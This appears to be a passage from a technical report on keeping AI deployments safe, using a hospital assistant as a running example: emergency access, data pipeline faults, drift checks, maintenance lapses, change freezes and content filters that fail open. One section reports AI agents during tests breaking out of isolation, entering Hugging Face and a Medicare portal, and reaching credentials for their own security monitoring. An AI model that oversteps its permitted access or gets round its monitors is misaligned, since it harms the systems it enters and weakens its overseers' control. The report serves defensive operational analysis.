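The machine that grants emergency access should also end it, using its own clock, after four hours for example. If expiry depends on the control plane to delete an account, the access may last as long as the outage or longer. An engineer who needs more time can renew it. The credential, however, has to stay valid for months in a safe, which makes it valuable to a thief, so staff should replace it after each use.

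Each use of break-glass access should immediately alert someone other than the user and write a record somewhere the outage can't affect. Within a day or so, a reviewer should compare what the user did with the stated reason and undo any leftover changes. This works only if emergencies are rare. If 60 clinicians use break-glass access after a major accident and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 15 hours. The hospital can prepare a limited role for visiting physicians in advance, so that most of them never need break-glass access.

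Break-glass access should replace only the permission check. A physician who gets in this way still needs the dose-limit check, perhaps more than usual.

### AI agents that acted outside their permitted scope

Locked-out users complain within minutes when authentication fails, but an operator may not find out about a network isolation failure for weeks because everything appears to work. In 2026, several AI companies reported that their agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had reached systems they had no permission to use.

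OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during routine cybersecurity tests in July and entered systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

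Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had confirmation only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that they were already revoked. Axios reports that the agents had also gained access to 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. Access to those credentials made the monitoring a poor safeguard against the agents.

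A breach in Australia took much longer to discover. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Days since the breach |
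|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, which it could do only because it had kept the records. The breach went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 29 days to email the agency. Better detection would have shortened only the first period. The email was then left for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

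OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that this monitoring had enabled the company to report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is the company's own account of one case, but 48 hours is much shorter than 83 days.

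The speed of agents also affects how long permissions can safely be cached. Fortune reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Over four to five days, that is roughly 150 to 180 an hour. An agent working at that rate could attempt well over a hundred actions in an hour of leftover access, which a dismissed employee might not use at all. Agents' permissions therefore need to expire sooner than people's, and operators need a way to stop an agent without waiting for any cache to expire.

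Isolation also needs regular tests, because nobody complains when it fails. The hospital could run a small program inside the assistant's restricted network that tries every few minutes to contact an outside address that should be blocked, and sets off an alarm if it succeeds. The test covers only the routes that someone thought to try, so it can't replace a record of all outgoing connections.

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November 2026 that Australia plans to require companies to report such incidents immediately. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review behind the plan asks officials to consider reporting deadlines but creates no duty to report and sets no start date.

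## How do data pipelines feed a model wrong inputs?

A model with the right permissions can still receive the wrong data. A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, converts it into the form the model expects and delivers it. In the hospital assistant, it includes the patient-data feed and the guideline search. Pipeline faults often go unnoticed because a model will produce an answer from almost any input in the right format. For example, the software processes a weight of 70 kilograms the same way whether a nurse measured it this morning, measured it last year or never measured it at all.

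Engineers often implicitly assume that every data source will stay available and keep the statistical properties it had during training. In *Beyond the technical challenges for deploying Machine Learning solutions*, Flaounas (2017) warned from experience at the software company Atlassian that losing a single source can reduce a system's performance to zero.

### Faults that leave the input looking normal

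Data can arrive too late. Suppose a blood test at 6:00 shows that a patient's kidneys are failing, but the feed doesn't deliver the result until noon. At 9:00, an AI assistant drafts a drug order using yesterday's result, which was correct at the time and has the right format. The dose-limit check uses the same result and approves a dose that the patient's kidneys can no longer handle. When the new result arrives, no program rechecks the order.

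Values can also be missing. Many programs can't calculate with a blank, so engineers fill it with a default, such as an average. If the default weight is 70 kilograms and a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, a 45-kilogram patient with no recorded weight gets 700 milligrams instead of 450, or 56% too much. Similarly, if the allergy service fails and the feed passes on an empty list, the model receives the same input as for a patient with no allergies.

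A change of format can alter the meaning of a number. If a software update starts sending weights in pounds instead of kilograms, a 70-kilogram patient's weight arrives as 154. The assistant reads this as kilograms and drafts 2.2 times the correct dose. No program rejects the number, because some adults weigh 154 kilograms. A new unit for creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, is easier to notice because a normal value of 1 milligram per decilitre becomes 88 micromoles per litre, and 88 milligrams per decilitre would be impossible.

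Duplicate rows appear when a program resends data after a timeout or when a query finds the same item in two places. If a patient's medication list shows a 5-milligram blood thinner twice, the model may treat the daily dose as 10 milligrams. Each row is valid on its own, so checking rows one at a time doesn't catch the duplicate.

The guideline search relies on an index, a copy of the documents arranged for fast lookup. If the hospital revises a guideline on Monday and the program that rebuilds the index fails that night, the search keeps returning the old text, and the assistant cites a real guideline that no longer applies. Sometimes the new version enters the index but the old one stays, so the wording of a question determines which version the model receives.

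Many search systems convert questions and documents into lists of numbers and compare the lists. If engineers update the conversion for questions but not for the stored documents, the search still ranks the documents, but poorly. Indexing faults can last a long time. One left a company's assistant answering from irrelevant documents for nine days.

### When live data differs from training data

Hospitals often train models on a research database, which receives records after staff have completed and corrected them. In use, the model has only the data that has arrived so far. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this mismatch at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model estimated each patient's risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection, from 8,070 yes-or-no inputs.

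Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the researchers built a live pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. They ran the model on live data for nearly a year without showing clinicians the scores. They then extracted the same patients' data from the research database and compared the two versions.

Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the research data and the live data on at least one day of a patient's stay, and 20% differed on more than 1% of days. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Ötles and colleagues measured accuracy as the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the infection than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The model's AUROC was 0.783 with research data and 0.767 with live data, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

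The two risk scores differed by much more than this average in 46 hospital stays, where the gap exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The live pipeline had failed to run on many days in 41 of those stays. A feed of admissions, discharges and transfers had begun to lag in mid-December, and the model produced no scores on 10 of the study's 356 days.

Medication history made the largest difference to accuracy. Replacing only the medication inputs with the research versions raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 for the first half of the study. The live pipeline had to combine two sources to cover each patient's last 90 days because the newest entries had not yet reached the research database.

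The way researchers fill gaps in training data can cause a similar mismatch. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) filled gaps in the data for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They used the last known value or, if there was none, the next later one. Using a later value works on a finished record, but a live system can't use a blood test that nobody has taken yet. Engineers have to fill those gaps differently when the model is in use, so it receives inputs unlike those it learned from.

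### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Duplicate rows in a model's input file caused what Cloudflare calls its worst outage since 2019. The company uses a machine-learning model to give each web request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers can use the scores to block bots. A file lists the model's inputs, known as features, and Cloudflare regenerates it every five minutes to keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

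At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions in the database that generates the feature file. They wanted each query to run under its user's own account instead of a shared one, to allow finer limits. The query for the feature file looked up a table's columns using the table's name, but did not specify the database. Before the change, it returned only the main database's columns. Afterwards, it also returned those of the underlying tables, so the same features appeared more than once.

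Cloudflare's software reserves memory for up to 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use, but the new file exceeded this limit. Doubling 60 features would give only 120, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how the file passed 200 beyond saying that the number of rows more than doubled.

The file's effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes on web traffic, handled a customer's site. The new proxy crashed and returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore also blocked many real visitors, and those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The zero had the same effect as the default weight in the hospital example, because customers' rules treated a missing score as a very low one.

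The errors came and went, which made the cause hard to find. Engineers were gradually updating the database's machines, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated one. If half the machines had the update, each new file had an even chance of being good, so the network could recover for five or ten minutes and then fail again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, also went down by coincidence, and engineers at first suspected a large attack.

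| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (Cloudflare gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reroute the Workers KV store and the Access login service, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier version |
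| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare detected the problem within minutes but took another two hours to trace the errors to the file. Meanwhile, its debugging tools slowed the network. They automatically add information to unhandled errors, and there were so many errors that this used a lot of processor time.

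Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard from 11:30 to 13:10. Logins failed again from 14:40, after the main repair, because a backlog of attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard. Engineers added capacity, and it recovered at about 15:30.

The limit of 200 features detected the bad file, but the new proxy failed because its code had no safe way to respond. Cloudflare (2026) has since changed its software to reject a file it can't read and keep using the old one, or to let traffic through if there is no old one. The company also releases such files gradually and rolls them back if its monitors detect a problem.

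These measures would contain a crash, but they might not stop a silent failure. If the query had returned each of the 60 features twice, the file would have stayed within the limit and the model could have run on duplicated inputs without an error. A check for repeated feature names would have caught the fault at any file size.

### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

A model's output can also change suddenly when the pipeline is working correctly. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital sends an alert when the score reaches 6. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, after nurses reported getting more alerts than they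 could handle.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the counts by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week begins | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
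| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and alerts rose by 43% between the first week in the table and the week that began 21 days after the first case. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average.

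The cancellations alone can't account for the increase. The later week had 3,525 fewer patients, but even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the patients who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they report no fault in the data feed, so the inputs could have been correct throughout.

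A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), compared the original model with a version released in 2022, using data from 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't settle what happened in 2020, but it found that the new version was more accurate in all four health systems studied. Staff using the new version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. More than 100 health-care organisations still used the original model in August 2025.

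Epic also takes a cautious approach to missing data in the new version. It recommends discarding scores from the first hour after a patient arrives if there is no blood count, because they vary too much. Depending on the health system, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that hour and had no blood count, so the model gave no usable warning. Staff can at least notice a missing score, whereas one calculated from a default blood count would look like any other.

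### Checks on freshness, format and range

A freshness check compares the age of a value with a limit. It should calculate the age from the time of measurement, because a feed can deliver last week's result today. An old value may only mean that the patient didn't need another test, so the hospital should also monitor the feed as a whole. If the laboratory normally sends 120 results an hour at random times, only about two in a billion ten-minute periods would have no results. At night, with six results an hour, more than a third would have none, so the alarm has to allow for the time of day.

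A format check confirms that each record has the required fields, the right type of value and a stated unit. It can also reject duplicates, and it should distinguish "no allergies" from "allergies unknown". Data from an organisation's own systems needs the same checks as data from outside. Cloudflare traced its November outage and another on 5 December to code that relied on its inputs always being valid.

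A range check rejects impossible values but can miss errors that fall within the accepted range. If a hospital accepts adult weights from 30 to 250 kilograms, the check would pass a 70-kilogram patient whose weight arrived as 154 because the feed had switched to pounds. Comparing the value with the patient's weight from a week earlier would catch the error, because a gain of 84 kilograms in that time is impossible.

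### The population stability index

Some faults are visible only across many records. One patient without a recorded weight is normal, but a sudden increase in such patients suggests a problem with the feed. A distribution check compares current data with reference data from a time when the system worked well.

Banks use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether the customers they assess still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. It is the most widely used measure of this type, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The analyst divides the data into groups and calculates

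PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of the reference data in group j, Pⱼ is the share of the current data in that group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The index is zero if every share is unchanged and increases as the current shares differ more from the reference shares.

Suppose weights were missing for 2% of patients in the reference data and are now missing for 20%.

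| Group | Reference share | Current share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight missing | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 × ln(10) | 0.414 |
| Weight present | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 × ln(0.816) | 0.037 |
| Total | | | | 0.451 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The result of about 0.45 is well above 0.25. These levels are rules of thumb, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2. In this example, the share of missing weights would have to reach about 12% to trigger an alarm at 0.2 and about 14% at 0.25. A hospital that considers 10% missing dangerous needs a lower threshold or a direct limit on missing values.

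The index is also unreliable for small samples. If a ward sorts its 40 patients' weights into ten groups that were equally common in the reference data, at least one group will be empty about 14% of the time by chance alone, which makes the index infinite. The index also becomes infinite if the reference data had no missing weights and one is missing now.

With large samples, significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the proportion of men among 100,000 credit customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the difference. The population stability index (PSI) for the same change is only 0.0001.

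### What the checks miss

Each check catches some faults and misses others.

| Fault | Freshness | Format | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney result six hours late | Yes, if the limit is strict enough | No | No | Rarely |
| Missing weights replaced by 70 kilograms | No | No | No | Yes, if there are many |
| Weights in pounds | No | Yes, if the feed states the unit | Only for heavy patients | Yes, if there are many |
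| Drug listed twice | No | Yes, if it looks for duplicates | Rarely | Only if it is common |
| Outdated guideline index | Yes, if the index has a date | No | No | No |
| Two patients' weights swapped | No | No | Rarely | No |

Swapped records are particularly hard to detect. If the feed swapped weights among patients so that everyone in the hospital had someone else's, the distribution of weights would stay the same and the population stability index (PSI) would be zero, even though nearly every dose based on weight would be wrong.

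Averaging over a long period can hide a short fault. If weights are missing for 20% of patients on one day and for 2% on the other 29 days of the month, the monthly average is 2.6% and the PSI is less than 0.002. Subasri and colleagues found the same effect in data from seven Toronto hospitals. Their check detected no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows.

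Their check also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks. The upgrade may have had little effect on the model, or the check may not have been sensitive enough to detect it.

Shifts in several inputs can also cancel out in the model's output. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two changes among a bank's customers, one that raises the predicted risk of default and one that lowers it. An analyst who watches only the average prediction would conclude that nothing had changed. In the hospital, the average recommended dose could stay the same while some patients received too much and others too little.

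An alarm doesn't show whether the patients changed or the pipeline broke. In the sepsis case, a distribution check could have raised an alarm even though every input was correct. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a new lender enters a bank's market and runs a credit enquiry on everyone. Each customer then appears riskier to the bank, although nobody's finances have changed. Someone has to investigate an alarm before resetting the reference data, because a fault that becomes part of the reference will no longer trigger one.

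Comparing individual inputs with the original records can detect errors that don't show up in the inputs' distribution, including swapped weights. Ötles and colleagues did this for a whole year's data, but a hospital could check 50 random live inputs each day. If 1% of inputs are wrong, the sample has a 39% chance of including at least one error on a given day and a 92% chance over five days. Some differences will be harmless, because clinicians sometimes correct a record after the model has used it.

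## What happens when maintenance is put off or rushed?

Comparing 50 live inputs with the original records takes time every day, and the hospital assistant appears to work just as well on days when nobody does it. Much of the upkeep of an AI deployment also takes time and can be skipped with no visible effect at first. The table lists the main tasks, with estimates of how soon neglect would show, based on how each part works.

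| Task | Effect of neglect | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing certificates and keys | Components can't connect to each other | The moment one expires |
| Installing security patches | A known weakness stays open | When an attacker uses it, which may be never |
| Tuning alerts | False alarms pile up and staff stop responding | Within weeks, though the missed alarm may come much later |
| Updating the dose table and guidelines | Checks and answers follow old practice | When a clinician spots an outdated limit or answer |
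| Retraining or replacing the model | Accuracy falls as patients and treatments change | Gradually, over months or years |
| Refreshing the evaluation set, the test questions used to judge new versions | The model keeps passing tests that no longer resemble its work | Seldom before users complain |
| Rehearsing recovery | Backups don't work and staff don't know the steps | In the next outage |

People notice an expired certificate because the service stops. A hospital with 40 certificates that each last a year has to renew one about every nine days. If staff remember 99% of the renewals, they will miss one every two and a half years on average. Automatic renewal should do better, but if the renewal program breaks, staff may not find out until the next certificate expires.

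A broken backup gets no attention until someone tests it or needs it. If it fails at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of T and repair it at once, the share of time it is out of order is roughly

λT / 2

as long as T is short compared with the usual time between failures. A backup that breaks once every two years on average is out of order about 2% of the time with monthly tests. With yearly tests, the figure is 21% (the exact formula gives slightly less than the approximation). If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is broken after five years is 92%.

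### How operations drift towards danger

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why organisations let such protections lapse. He wrote that people at work always have some freedom in how they do a task, within three boundaries beyond which the organisation fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe.

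Managers push for efficiency, which makes economic failure less likely, and staff look for easier methods, which reduces overwork. Both pressures also move the work closer to the point where it becomes unsafe. People vary their methods a little from day to day and keep the ones that save effort or money, so this happens without anyone having to decide to take a risk.

Layered protections hide this movement. When one layer is missing, the others still work and nothing visible happens, so the people who dropped it get no warning. They also can't see what other departments have dropped. In the running example, the software team might stop sending the daily test order because it clutters the pharmacy's screen. The pharmacy might double-check fewer orders because it trusts the dose-limit check. Each decision is reasonable only if the other department hasn't cut back its own checks.

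Rasmussen concludes that blaming the final mistake does little good, because without it another would probably have triggered the accident later. He also doubts that wider safety margins last, since people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people near it. The hospital could do this by displaying the date each protection last passed a test.

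Rasmussen models how accidents develop but doesn't measure how fast organisations drift. He supports the model with court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These reports can't show how many other organisations drifted the same way but corrected themselves in time.

### The safety systems at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. More than 40 tons of it escaped over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts immediate deaths at close to 3,800. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000.

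The plant had several protections against such a release. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, gives the dates when most of them were lost.

| Protection | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C, where it reacts slowly | Shut down since June, with the MIC at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction in the tank | Disconnected and never reset for the higher temperature |
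| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October, manual start only |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance, start date unknown |
| Water spray | Absorb gas released near the ground | Unable to reach the top of the vent stack |

According to the extracts in *UCC's Report*, Union Carbide's investigators acknowledged that a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and given the operators considerably more time to act. Pressure in the tank rose from 1.1 bar at 10:20 pm to 1.7 bar at 11:00 pm, and the shift changed in between. The new operator took the reading as normal because it was within the permitted range. A supervisor started the scrubber's pumps only after the gauge had reached the top of its scale, by about 12:15 am.

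*Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes a plant that was losing money and closing down, where a 1983 savings programme made deep cuts in staffing, maintenance and training. Local managers also underestimated the danger of the methyl isocyanate (MIC) still in storage after production stopped in October. The National Research Council also lists reduced staffing, high turnover and poor maintenance among the causes that earlier investigations identified.

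How the water got in remains disputed. The official Indian explanation is that workers washed out pipes without first inserting a barrier, while a report commissioned by Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Macleod describes two further theories and notes that there was never a thorough independent investigation. The state of the safety systems is much less disputed, and Union Carbide had little reason to exaggerate their failure. Macleod argues that working safety systems could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe, however the water got in.

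Bhopal is most comparable to software in the way its protections lapsed. One financial pressure weakened several layers of protection over months, with no visible effect on daily operation. As with the alarm at Bhopal, staff may mute a monitoring alert when a system starts to run outside its old limits, instead of setting a new limit. And just as the plant stored MIC, an assistant that a hospital has stopped using may still hold patient records and working passwords.

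But software is much easier to test than a chemical plant. A hospital can send a test order through its dose-limit check every few minutes, whereas nobody could release toxic gas to check the scrubber. Engineers can also restore a program in minutes, while a corroded pipe takes much longer to replace. However, one bad update can disable a software protection on every machine at once. Bhopal therefore supports Rasmussen's mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how often the same thing happens in AI deployments.

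### Maintenance debt and model drift

Software engineers use the term technical debt for the future work that a quick solution creates. Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (2015). According to the summary in Alenezi's *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), the paper's main points are that the model's code is only a small part of a working system and that the data around it creates debts that ordinary software doesn't have.

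One risk is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. If a pharmacy's stock-ordering program reads an AI assistant's drafts, an otherwise harmless change to their format could stop deliveries. Another risk is the unstable data dependency, an input that may change over time, such as a laboratory feed whose owner may change the units.

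The 2015 paper predates today's language models, which have added prompts and searchable document libraries to the things that need maintaining. Alenezi treats a system's behaviour as the joint result of its code, data, data definitions, model, prompts and computing environment, so an engineer trying to reproduce last month's answer needs the version of each that was in use then.

A model can also get worse when none of these parts has changed. Model drift is the growing mismatch between a model and the conditions it is used in, for example when a hospital begins to treat a new group of patients. Alenezi proposes constant monitoring, with a planned response to each signal: continue, retrain, return to an earlier version, switch to a simpler method or ask a person to decide. He adds that case studies have found this recurring work to be the largest part of a system's total cost, which makes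 it an obvious target for savings.

Recent evidence on drift monitoring is limited. Alenezi reviews earlier work, without new data, and finds that most studies are literature reviews, interviews or reports from single organisations, so the size of any benefit is unknown. He also cites a finding that many drift detection methods fail without alerting anyone. Drift monitors therefore need maintenance too, including regular review of the time window over which they compare data.

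Replacing a deployed model can take years. Many organisations were still using the original Epic Sepsis Model three years after Epic released its successor. Wong and colleagues did not publish their comparison of the two until 2026, so before then hospitals deciding whether to upgrade had less evidence to weigh against the cost and disruption.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

A hospital that rents its model leaves much of this upkeep to the supplier, and the supplier's changes can make answers worse without producing an error. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude models.

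| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix released from 4 September, with the last platform due by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The software could discard the most likely next token | Rolled back from 4 September, and on 12 September for another model |

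The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for the other two faults.

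Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the problems to the bugs alone. The incident is therefore not evidence that overload makes answers worse, although a change to the company's load balancing made one bug up to 20 times as common.

A repair exposed the token-selection fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in a fast approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic doesn't describe the work as rushed, so this may have been a careful clean-up that still exposed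 an old problem.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 test questions correctly 90% of the time. Its score will typically vary by nine or ten answers through chance. If the wrong servers raise the error rate by ten percentage points, misrouting 0.8% of the questions lowers the score by less than one answer on average. Misrouting 16% lowers it by 16, a drop that chance could still produce in a single run. A test that bypasses the live routing system wouldn't detect the fault.

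Users noticed the faulty answers first, but their complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for all the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

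A hospital would face the same conflict, because its most useful evidence is in confidential records. Staff can partly avoid this by sending the same invented patient cases through the live assistant every hour and reading the answers in full. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build debugging tools that preserve privacy.

### A second postmortem in April 2026

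Seven months later, the company explained another decline in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and the API was unaffected. Three changes overlapped:

- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. They reversed this after 34 days, when users said they preferred better answers.
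- On 26 March, they tried to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour by deleting old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. The fix took 15 days.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop for two models, and they removed it after four days.

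All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, which fits Rasmussen's account of pressure towards efficiency. Anthropic had tested them. The instruction went through several weeks of internal testing, and the session bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of them run only internally, made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

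Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 incident, yet its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. It now plans to have more employees use the same version as customers, and it promises gradual releases and soak periods for any change that might reduce the quality of answers. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. This has to include realistic use, because a tester who never left a session idle for an hour would not have triggered the March bug, however long the trial lasted.

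### Should operators freeze changes during stress?

A change freeze is a period in which nobody may alter a system except in an emergency. It can prevent outages caused by faulty changes, such as those at OpenAI in December 2024, Google Cloud in June 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025. Engineers already dealing with a surge also have less time to notice a faulty change. But postmortems don't record the failures that changes prevented, so they can't show how much a freeze would help overall.

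A freeze on changes from 24 August 2025 would have prevented the second and third bugs, and the change that made the first one worse. But it would have left the first bug in place, and a strict freeze would have blocked its repair on 4 September.

Whether to make a repair during a change freeze or wait depends on how quickly staff would notice if the repair failed. Suppose an error in a hospital's dose table lets through one unsafe draft every five days, and the freeze has ten days left. Waiting would let through two unsafe drafts. Correcting the table has a 1% chance of disabling the whole dose-limit check, which normally stops 40 unsafe drafts a day. If nobody noticed for ten days, 400 would get through, so correcting the table would let through an average of four, and waiting is safer. If a test order revealed the failure within an hour, fewer than two would get through, the average would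 fall to about 0.02, and correcting the table would be safer.

A sensible change freeze stops new features and optional improvements but allows urgent repairs that staff can test immediately. Staff should also be able to renew certificates that are about to expire, patch weaknesses that attackers are already using, and return to a version that worked. Alenezi points out that returning to an old model may also mean restoring the data definitions and search index it used. These exceptions still need a gradual release, because even an update to a security product can be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024.

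The end of a freeze is also risky. If staff normally make five changes a day, a freeze of ten working days leaves 50 waiting. If each has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 40%, whether staff release the changes together or separately. But releasing all 50 in one evening makes a failure harder to trace, because the cause could be any of the 50 changes or an interaction between any of the 1,225 pairs.

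## When a safety check is unavailable, should requests pass or stop?

A bad release, an overload or an expired certificate can disable a safety check while requests keep arriving. The operator then has to let them through unchecked (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). Every check also needs a time limit, so the same choice comes up on ordinary days when a check takes too long. If the operator never decides, the supplier's default applies.

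### What the providers document

Azure OpenAI still completes a request if its content filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of a problem is an error in the filter results field with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises callers to check for this error.

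Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this behaviour in October 2024, but its example omitted the final "s" from the field's name. A program based on that example might check the wrong field, find no error and treat the answer as filtered. A customer who prefers to fail closed can discard every response that contains the error, provided the text hasn't already reached the user.

Google makes a similar choice for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, as of October 2026, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota problems as errors, so a surge that exhausts the quota could stop requests, even though a complete outage of Model Armor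 would let them pass.

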